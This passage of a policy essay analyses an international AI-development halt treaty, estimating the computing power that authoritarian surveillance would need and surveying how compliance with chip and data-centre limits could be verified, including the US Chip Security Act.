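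Whether this argument is convincing depends mostly on what one expects from AI. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told critics that it makes no sense to worry about Plan A concentrating power while ignoring superintelligence, which would concentrate it far more. But Buterin doesn't know whether superintelligence is coming soon, and would side with the critics if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Mowshowitz agrees that governments should not adopt the plan in that case.

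Who wins the AI race matters less to people who already live under the Chinese Communist Party, because the party would control AI in their country with or without an agreement with Washington. An agreement might limit how powerful the party's AI became, but it would also give the party an official reason to watch every data centre in the country.

### Safeguards, with and without independent courts

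Sastry and colleagues recommend several protections, and other writers have added more. Most of these protections depend on courts that can rule against the government, which Chinese and Russian courts cannot do in matters their leaders care about.

Exempting consumer hardware would prevent a treaty about data centres from giving anyone the right to search homes. The exemption would weaken monitoring only slightly at present, since Sastry and colleagues calculate that renting enough computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million, far more than an individual or a university laboratory could afford. In China, the exemption would keep foreign inspectors out of homes without judges having to enforce it, because Beijing would have its own reasons to refuse them entry, but it would not stop the Chinese police from entering.

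Inspectors could learn how much computing a data centre had done, or simply whether it had obeyed the rules, without seeing anything else. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes one method, in which the operator keeps the records and sends the inspector only a signed hash of each. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it changes if anyone alters them. The inspector can later choose some records at random and have the operator run them through a sealed computer, which outputs only an answer in a form both sides have agreed on.

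This could prevent foreign inspectors from reading private messages or stealing business secrets. But it requires the operator to keep the original records for as long as an inspector might ask about them, which rules out zero data retention. A government that controls the operator could demand the records, and the hashes would prove they were genuine.

The risk of concentrating power also depends on which questions the sealed computer is allowed to answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, hosted on MIRI's website, describes a similar design that could confirm that a data centre ran only approved models for permitted uses. The evidence this system collects can identify each individual run of a model. If two governments agreed to add political organising to the forbidden uses, they could use the same equipment to look for it.

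Authority could be divided by giving several parties keys to a shared switch that starts computing jobs. This would prevent one official from approving a dangerous project alone, but Sastry and colleagues warn that it gives enormous power to everyone who can refuse. If there are five keys and a job needs all of them, any one party can block it. If it needs only three, no single party can block it, but any three can exclude the other two.

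Buterin prefers a switch that would stop everyone's chips to one that lets its owner cut off selected opponents. A ruler would have little use for a universal switch against a dissident, because it would also shut down the ruler's own systems.

Dividing authority among governments is the safeguard most likely to work without courts, because each government would defend its own key. But an American official with a key would use it to protect American security, and probably wouldn't stop Chinese computing to help a Chinese journalist. To protect citizens, some of the keys would have to belong to people in the citizens' own country who could defy its ruler and keep their jobs.

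Sastry and colleagues want laws that restrict what regulators may ask for, along with yearly reviews of the rules, protection for whistleblowers, public reports and the right to appeal to a judge. These measures would stop officials from quietly extending their powers, provided someone independent could enforce them. Krier mocks the AI Futures Project for promising that the Chinese public would see what regulators were doing and why, and for suggesting that courts might be a useful "backstop". His criticism is fair for China, where the Communist Party controls the courts.

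An expiry date would force governments to justify the system again every few years, but in an autocracy it could make matters worse. When the agreement lapsed, the foreign inspectors would leave and the ruler would no longer have to obey its limits, but the taps, registers and trained staff would remain.

Buterin suggests imposing strict controls only after agreed warning signs appear, such as unemployment above 25%. That would avoid building the system for a danger that never arises. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because AI developers have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

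Publishing training methods would make secret loyalties harder to hide and help outsiders judge whether regulators are treating companies fairly. The AI Futures Project prefers this to publishing the models, because people can read code more easily than billions of parameters. A reader of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* disagreed, saying that more of today's auditing tools work on the finished model. One of the plan's authors then acknowledged that most of the training data would stay closed to the public, although AI systems could examine it on the public's behalf.

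Governments might also abandon openness if they became frightened enough. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and making it a serious crime to share that knowledge. One author objected that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to something like this given enough political support and a way to reduce the harm.

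Publication has one advantage even in a country without free courts, because the government can't take back what people abroad have already read. If a Chinese company secretly made its models loyal to one faction of the Communist Party, foreign researchers might find out. They could do much less about a model that Beijing openly required to serve the party. Censors could also keep their findings from most people in China.

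## Whether control of chips reaches the uses that matter

The MIRI draft would let a government keep using AI to watch its people, because it limits training but leaves existing models in use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later MIRI paper, explains this choice. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone who has the finished model can run it on a few. To control its use, inspectors would have to monitor even very small clusters. Barnett thinks that may be too difficult, and would rather prevent anyone from training dangerous models.

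How much controls on chips would hinder a dictator depends on how much computing each kind of repression needs and whether existing models are good enough for it. Few figures have been published, so most of the estimates below are only illustrations.

### Faces and messages

Face recognition needs very little computing power. The software reduces each face to a few hundred numbers and looks for the closest match on a list. With 512 numbers per face, comparing one face with a list of a million people takes about a billion operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. The Chinese police departments that Beraja and colleagues studied bought face recognition years before the H100 existed. Sania and colleagues conclude from their six systems that authoritarian uses of AI don't depend on highly capable models.

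Reading everyone's private messages is a newer possibility, since it takes a language model to understand them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1.4 billion people, roughly China's population, each write 1,500 tokens a day. A token is a word or a piece of one. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^10. If its chips spend 40% of their capacity on useful work, the government needs

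$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{9} \times 1{,}500 \times 2 \times 10^{10}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400} \approx 1{,}200 \text{ H100s}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, these chips would cost about $38 million. Russia has about a tenth as many people and would need about 120. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unregistered could read the messages of 18 million people, which is more than the population of Moscow.

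Each of these assumptions could be wrong by a lot:

| Change to the estimate | H100s needed | Share of China's roughly 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0.06% |
| Chips at 10% of capacity | 4,900 | 0.2% |
| Ten times as much text | 12,000 | 0.6% |
| A model ten times larger | 12,000 | 0.6% |
| All three changes | 490,000 | 24% |
| A model a tenth the size reads everything, and one ten times larger rereads 1% | 240 | 0.01% |

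A government would run short of chips only if all three assumptions were badly wrong at once. Competent engineers would probably build something like the system in the last row, in which a small model discards most of the messages. The estimate covers only reading. A model that also wrote a report on each person would need more chips, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model writes. The government would also have to obtain the text, which encryption may prevent.

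Chinese figures suggest that the computing needed to read the whole country's messages is easy to find. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives the industry ministry's total for AI computing in June 2026, which equals about 2.2 million H100s and is close to the outside estimates. Chinese models were handling more than 500 trillion tokens a day by then, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Reading all the messages would add 2.1 trillion tokens a day, or 0.4%. Huxiu's *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026) reports that one company's count can vary almost fourfold with the definition used, but even if the national total were four times too high, the share would be under 2%.

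The work wouldn't need American chips either. Huxiu reports that the AI company Zhipu ran public tests of a new model entirely on Chinese chips, and that one of the test platforms advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. That is nearly 50 times what the message reader would need.

Censors check much the same text, but must check it before it spreads, so they need enough chips for the busiest hours. If traffic at those hours were three times the average, 3,600 H100s could check everything people write. Censorship also worked well enough before language models, when people applied lists of forbidden words.

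### Video and propaganda

A shortage of chips would matter much more for video. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, imagines a model processing one frame from each of 100 million American security cameras every ten seconds. At 1,000 tokens per frame and ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, gives a rate of roughly ten cents per hour of video, at which processing footage from the same cameras would cost nearly $90 billion a year.

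Patel's cameras would produce 864 trillion tokens a day, more than all of China's models handled in June 2026. Processing them with the 10-billion-parameter model from the message estimate would take 500,000 H100s. But if simpler software first picked out 1% of the frames, 5,000 chips would be enough. The police could also store the footage and search it after a protest. Schneier (2026) notes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that AI can already answer plain-language questions about recorded video.

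Writing propaganda takes less computing power than analysing video. A model writing 500 tokens of personalised propaganda every day for each of 1.4 billion people would need about 3,200 H100s, even if the chips ran at only 5% of capacity. Existing models are good at faking pictures. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults could identify only 54% of the AI images from models released since 2025, compared with 71% of those from early versions of the image generator Midjourney. Guessing would get about half right. A stronger model might still be better at changing people's minds.

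### Weapons and officials

A drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio must carry its own computer. An H100, a data-centre chip, draws up to 700 watts, so designers choose small processors and small models for steering and recognising targets. A register of data-centre chips would not include those processors. Commanding thousands of armed machines in a restless city without human officers is much harder, and a ruler would want far more reliable models for that than today's.

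Replacing officials would probably take the most computing power. Suppose AI agents did the work of 10 million officials, and each agent processed 10 million tokens a day with a model of 100 billion parameters. They would need about 580,000 H100s, more than a quarter of China's stock. The token count is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

AI models aren't yet ready to replace employees. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's real work, including the two that led its own capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in the army, the government and business within 20 years.

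### What limits on training would leave alone

A ban on larger training runs would therefore do nothing to limit face recognition, censorship or the reading of messages, and little to limit propaganda. It might keep a ruler from getting AI good enough to run ministries or command an army. That would still be a considerable benefit, because such AI would replace most of the people who can now refuse an order.

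Limiting the number of chips a country has could in principle restrict surveillance too, but surveillance would be among the last uses affected, because a government short of chips would give its security services what they asked for and leave the rest to companies. Export controls can therefore slow China's AI companies considerably before they limit what its secret police can do.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's own researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risks of four possible futures. They think an international halt would still leave a medium risk of "bad lock-in", which includes a stable global dictatorship. They give the same rating to continued private development with light regulation, and a worse one only to a race led by the American government. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt and high under light regulation.

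A treaty could also forbid particular uses. Barnett suggests that if someone created a dangerous model, inspectors might detect banned work on chips, such as AI research or the development of biological weapons, or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Beijing and Moscow would have to agree to add domestic surveillance to the banned uses, and it is hard to see why they would.

### Whether computing power stays scarce

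Even the expensive uses are getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The decline is fastest when a score is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

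Prices also fall because chips improve and because companies compete or sell at a loss, so the number of operations needed to run a model of fixed quality falls more slowly than the price. Even if that number fell only threefold a year, after about four years the message reader would need 16 chips instead of 1,200, and Patel's cameras would need about 6,000 instead of half a million.

Better algorithms weaken limits on training in the same way. The MIRI draft is based on a threefold yearly improvement, the lowest estimate Barnett cites. The highest is 60-fold. At the low rate, the computing needed to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below MIRI's limit of 10^24 in about four years, and at the high rate in little more than one. The high rate is doubtful. One reader of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* thought that 16- to 26-fold falls in cost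 were plausible for benchmark scores, though perhaps slightly high, and that they overstated algorithmic progress.

Barnett expects compute governance to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics processor can train a dangerous model. A good gaming card might perform about 3 × 10^21 useful operations in a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would come within that card's reach in about nine years at the low rate of progress and two and a half at the high one, though nobody knows whether either rate could continue that long.

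*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on researchers' access to chips would dramatically slow progress in algorithms, and recommends combining them with other measures, such as laws. This finding supports MIRI's reason for wanting to ban some research outright. But Barnett warns that such a ban would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

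A government that can't train a good model can download one. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they fit on an ordinary hard disk. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics processor are a year or less behind the frontier. Chinese companies' best models are also close to the American ones. On a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, Stanford HAI put Anthropic at 1,503 points and Alibaba at 1,449 in March 2026. That gap means people would prefer Alibaba's answer about 42% of the time.

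Adapting a finished model to police work also takes little computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is less than 10^22 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow without anyone's permission.

### Scattered machines and ordinary phones

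Training a model on small sets of chips linked over the internet is slow because the machines must keep exchanging updates. With typical home connections and the simplest method, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers can avoid most of this delay by letting each site train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results. The model then learns a little less well, and a run across 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as one in a single data centre.

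By the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used in frontier runs. They had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held. Epoch AI doubts that their organisers can gather enough chips to do so this decade. But the largest active network it found performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, enough to pass MIRI's limit in 13 days.

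Large developers can spread their training too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from training over the internet, which is sensible because each site would be big enough for inspectors to find. For small sites, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Skilled operators might disguise their traffic, and monitoring it would be more intrusive than keeping a register of chips.

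A government could use people's phones for repression much more easily than anyone could train a frontier model on them. Reading one person's 1,500 tokens takes 3 × 10^13 operations, which a phone performing a trillion useful operations a second would finish in half a minute. If the law required everyone to install a program that did this, the government would hardly need a data centre, and the program could read messages before the phone encrypted them. A 10-billion-parameter model takes up about 5 gigabytes even when compressed, which is too much for cheap phones, but a smaller model could select which messages to send to the police.

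### What a delay would be worth

Defenders of chip control can accept nearly all of this. They reply that better surveillance makes a government safer without making it permanent. Permanent rule, they argue, would require AI that could replace the army and the civil service and keep running after the ruler's death, and they expect such systems to need very large clusters. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the largest data centres now approach a gigawatt. A developer whose computing stayed the same for three years would have 1/125 as much as a rival who kept up with that growth. A participant in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* added that breakthroughs needing far less computing than frontier models have been rare.

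This is convincing for a contest between countries, but less so for a ruler's control of their own subjects, because replacing officials requires only AI that is good enough, not the best. Better algorithms will eventually make such AI possible on whatever chips the ruler is allowed to keep. Barnett points out that once anyone has trained such a model, other states may have no way to confirm that its owners have deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips early, since there may be no clear warning before it is too late.

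The delay could still be valuable. At the illustrative 2% yearly risk used earlier, a government has an 8% chance of falling within four years and a 26% chance within fifteen. MIRI's limit would gain roughly four years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and gaining fifteen would require much slower algorithmic progress. Xi Jinping is 73 and Vladimir Putin is 74, so a fifteen-year delay would probably force both countries to change leaders before an AI could succeed either man.

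## Whether a rival's compliance can be checked

A delay of fifteen years, or even four, would require the United States, China and Russia to keep to their limits the whole time. Each would want verification, a way to check on the others without relying on their word. Inspectors would need to find out where the chips are, what the declared chips are doing, and whether anyone is hiding more.

Governments would normally begin by declaring their chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks, but it gives inspectors something to compare with what they find. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected country. For example, a government can study satellite pictures of a rival without asking, but it needs permission to send inspectors.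 It can rely on chips that report on themselves only after there are rules about how companies build them.

### Where the chips are

Inspectors could start at the few plants in Taiwan that almost all leading chips pass through, recording each chip's serial number and tracking the chip through every sale to a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a review from MIRI, recommends this over searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. China also makes chips that never cross a border, so inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories too.

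At the data centre, inspectors would count the chips, compare the serial numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. They would then install cameras to make sure no chips left between visits. MIRI's *Summary* of the review, published in March 2026, says governments could do this almost immediately with current technology. Inspectors would need a good deal of access, but nobody would have to trust the chips.

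Location checks by signal timing need no visits. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

$$\text{greatest possible distance} = \frac{200 \text{ km per ms} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't get it there faster than the signal can travel. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

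The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, because the test fails if another machine can answer for it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could have a machine in Singapore answer for a chip in China. Chipmakers did not design current chips to withstand attack by a government with a good laboratory, so location checks are much better at catching ordinary smugglers than states.

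### What the declared chips are doing

A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is used for, and most chips that run models can also train them. Inspectors could find out how chips are used by comparing the operator's records, the traffic between the chips, and the results of rerunning some of the work.

The operator logs every job, including the model, the code and the data, and sends the inspectors a hash of each record, while network taps record the traffic between the chips. The inspectors then have a random sample of the jobs rerun in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results don't match the log or the recorded traffic, the operator has to explain the difference.

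Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and they check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and it would take about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

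This assumes that a check always recognises a false record. Chips don't always do their sums in the same order, so the same job can give slightly different results each time, and inspectors need to know how much difference can occur without cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, discusses ways to control this variation. It also lists recognising code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

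Sampling can't find work that the operator never logged. To detect unlogged work, inspectors could use compute accounting. They would estimate from power meters and other sensors how much computation the data centre has done, then subtract the logged work. The remainder has to be too small for a forbidden training run.

A stricter limit is harder to verify because the estimate must be more accurate. At 40% of capacity, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 useful operations a year. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could leave almost 8% of this unexplained. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, they could leave only 0.08%. An estimate based on electricity use is unlikely to be that accurate, since chips draw different amounts of power for different work.

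A simpler method is to make training impractical in data centres that are supposed only to answer questions. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. A group that writes 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, needs to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. To help other groups train a model with 100 billion parameters, it would have to exchange updates of about 200 gigabytes, and each would take nearly six days over a link of that speed. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The method is less secure against developers who compress their updates or share them rarely, and a link slow enough to stop them might also be too slow for work with video.

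Hardware-enabled mechanisms could do much of this automatically. These are features built into a chip or attached to it that report on its use or restrict it. One family of designs, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

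The equipment needed also depends on what governments have promised. Amodo builds such tools, and its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of promises they could check, such as that a data centre runs only a model that has passed certain tests, or that a company trains only with agreed code and data. Some tools can check several promises and others only one, so Amodo wants governments and companies to decide which promises matter most. One of its tools would prove that a machine had securely erased data. This might reassure a rival about that machine, but a copy of the erased data, such as a model, could still exist on another.

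### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A government that wants to prove it is complying with an agreement has to convince the rivals that most want to steal its secrets. A rival that copied a model would avoid the cost of training one, and it could learn what a country's commanders are planning from records of military work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency–security tradeoff and describes it as the central political problem for some agreements.

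Most proposed solutions work like the sealed computer described earlier, which gives inspectors an agreed answer without showing them the data. As an article in Lawfare explains, the other side can also confirm that the right program and data were used.

One way to do this is to use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip in which only code that both sides have approved can run. Nvidia's chips already offer one, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect it against a well-resourced state. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes instead that the evidence be examined on computers with no connection to any network. Its alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly while revealing nothing else, but the technique would first have to mature.

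Computers without network connections are useful only if both sides trust the building and everything in it. If American engineers supplied the machines, Beijing would worry that they had hidden a way to copy Chinese models, and Washington would have the same worry about Chinese machines. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both countries could guard together, and Harack and colleagues consider a site in a neutral country. A small cluster would be enough because it only has to re-run samples, so the two governments could also use simple, older hardware that their experts can examine thoroughly.

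Even a perfect sealed computer would let inspectors learn how many chips a military data centre had, and perhaps when it was busiest. Governments could avoid this by exempting military sites, but those sites would then be an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that a treaty may have to cover even the most sensitive uses, and look for methods that would still protect secrets.

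Some promises would be hard to check even with complete access. If a treaty banned models above a certain level of ability, someone would have to test what each model can do. Sealed computers could help confirm that the tested model is the one people are using. But MIRI says developers are still improving AI faster than evaluators are learning to test it.

### Chips nobody has declared

Nobody can prove that a country has no secret data centre. Inspectors can only become more confident that there is none by searching in many ways and finding nothing.

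Manufacturing records would be most useful for detecting lies about chips made after inspectors had reached the factories. They are a poor guide to older chips, because nobody knows how many China has. The earlier estimates of its stock ranged from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. If China had 2 million and declared 1.7 million, foreign analysts would have no strong reason to object, and the undeclared 300,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

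Satellites and electricity records could expose a big secret site. With its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts. The table shows what different numbers of hidden chips would need, and what they could do at 40% of capacity:

| Hidden H100s | Electricity | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
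| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 42 megawatts | 1 day | 3 months |
| 300,000 | 420 megawatts | 2 hours | 10 days |

A new building that uses 420 megawatts is hard to explain as anything but a data center. One that uses 42 might be a factory, and 1.4 megawatts is no more than a large hospital needs. So satellites and power data could help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, at least against large projects, but would do little to find a thousand chips being used in breach of MIRI's limit. The owner could also split those chips among several sites.

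Keeping people quiet is harder than disguising buildings. A large secret project needs engineers, electricians, suppliers and guards. Baker and colleagues recommend giving these people a narrow, confidential way to report violations, and letting inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 1% chance of telling someone abroad in a given year. The chance that at least one of them talks that year is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do.

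Both numbers would be lower in a country where the authorities read private messages and punish the families of informers. AI could make this worse by helping the security services find whistleblowers and by reducing the number of people needed to run a secret project. Monitoring that relies on whistleblowers would therefore work best in the United States, where whistleblowers can turn to courts and newspapers. It would become less reliable in China and Russia as their governments became more secure. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from a state, and warn that better lie detectors, which could help in interviews, would be open to abuse.

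Intelligence agencies can look for hidden chips without anyone's permission, by recruiting spies, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. But they often can't show their evidence to other countries without exposing how they got it, and a rival can dismiss an accusation made without evidence. An agreement could partly solve this problem by letting inspectors visit any suspicious site and treating a refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements already take refusals as a sign of cheating.

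### How soon these methods could work

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. They think each layer could verify compliance without the others if governments developed it fully. A government that distrusted one layer could then use the other five.

| Layer | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Shows the most about how people use it | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
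| Network taps | Companies could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Companies could add them to existing data centres | The analysis has unsolved problems and needs trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Some people may lie successfully |
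| National intelligence | Needs no permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified. But they expect states to be able to evade the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet. The other three layers could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

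Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms may quickly make small numbers of chips more powerful, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. They rate agreements by whether governments could verify them in 2025, and whether they could after five years of serious effort:

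| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

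For data centres, they propose installing simple monitoring devices in every one and building a shared data centre to examine the evidence privately.

Scher and Thiergart are a little less optimistic about the technology. They say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that governments could start checking compliance sooner by giving inspectors more access. If a crisis produced an agreement before the devices were ready, inspectors could count chips and watch the doors while engineers finished the devices. Both governments would dislike having more foreigners in sensitive buildings.

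The reports also differ on the smallest number of chips worth monitoring. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of anything above 16 chips. Baker and colleagues' confidence therefore doesn't extend to that treaty, and a 1,200-chip system for reading a whole country's messages could also fall below their range. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres, because several groups of 5,000 chips could train a large model together.

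These assessments are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND paper and the Oxford report, and Scher worked on both the Oxford report and MIRI's review. Most of the authors are also at Western institutions, so their work is better evidence of what might be possible than of what the Chinese government would accept.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, divides verification into three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The first presumably relies on people and records, the second on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and the third on equipment in the data centre. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and that governments and companies would have to help find arrangements both countries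 could accept. Their agreement suggests that researchers in both countries see the problem similarly, though it doesn't commit either government.

### Weapons, cameras and phones

Harack and colleagues see little prospect of regulating AI-enabled weapons in detail, even after years of work. Inspectors can leave equipment in a data centre, but a drone is small and mobile and may have no network connection for long periods. Its owner could replace the software minutes after an inspector left.

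A register of AI chips would also miss the small processors in drones. The secrecy problem is worse for drones, because an inspector who saw how one recognises its targets might learn how to hide from it, and no army wants a rival's device attached to weapons it may use against that rival. A treaty could more easily limit the number of drones or ban certain types, since inspectors could check compliance with some of these limits by looking at the drones from outside.

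Police cameras and phones are less secret than weapons, but there are far too many to inspect. Monitoring data centres might therefore show whether a government was training an AI that could command a robot police force, but it would not show what the robots were ordered to do.

### The H20 dispute

The United States has tried to introduce location checks without any agreement with China. In May 2025 members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had gone to a forbidden country. At the end of July, soon after Washington said it would again allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control the chip). Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and about "potential backdoors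 and vulnerabilities".

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. According to Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, the company introduced optional software in December 2025 that lets customers track their chips, and again denied that there was a "kill switch" for turning chips off remotely. Beijing may have had commercial motives for its accusations, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But its suspicion was not absurd, because American legislators were openly asking for chips that would report their location.

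After slow progress at first, the bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, defended it in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) as part of "winning the AI Arms Race". The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Foster admitted that they had put nothing in writing.

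Nvidia has since done part of what the bill proposes. On 30 November 2026 it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The software estimates location partly from signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the world's stock. Companies can evidently do rough location checks on a large scale, but this doesn't show the checks would withstand a government determined to cheat.

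The bill is also weaker than its name suggests. The version the committee approved lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and location signals. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also lists legal attestations, in which a company vouches for its chips. The office expects the work to need only ten more officials, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, so the department would rely heavily on what exporters told it. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so smugglers would have time to move chips back. Rehman also considers the deadline of a year after the bill becomes law too late.

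On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bill and related measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 9 December it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

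### Hardware that one side designs

The Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, so it would let Washington locate chips in other countries without letting anyone locate those in the United States. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, criticises a wider set of American proposals. It argues that location checks and visits by American officials would challenge the sovereignty and data security of the countries that host the chips, and that their data centres would come to resemble American "enclaves". Part of this criticism concerned a draft rule that Washington had withdrawn, but Chinese officials would probably object even more strongly to such checks in their own country.

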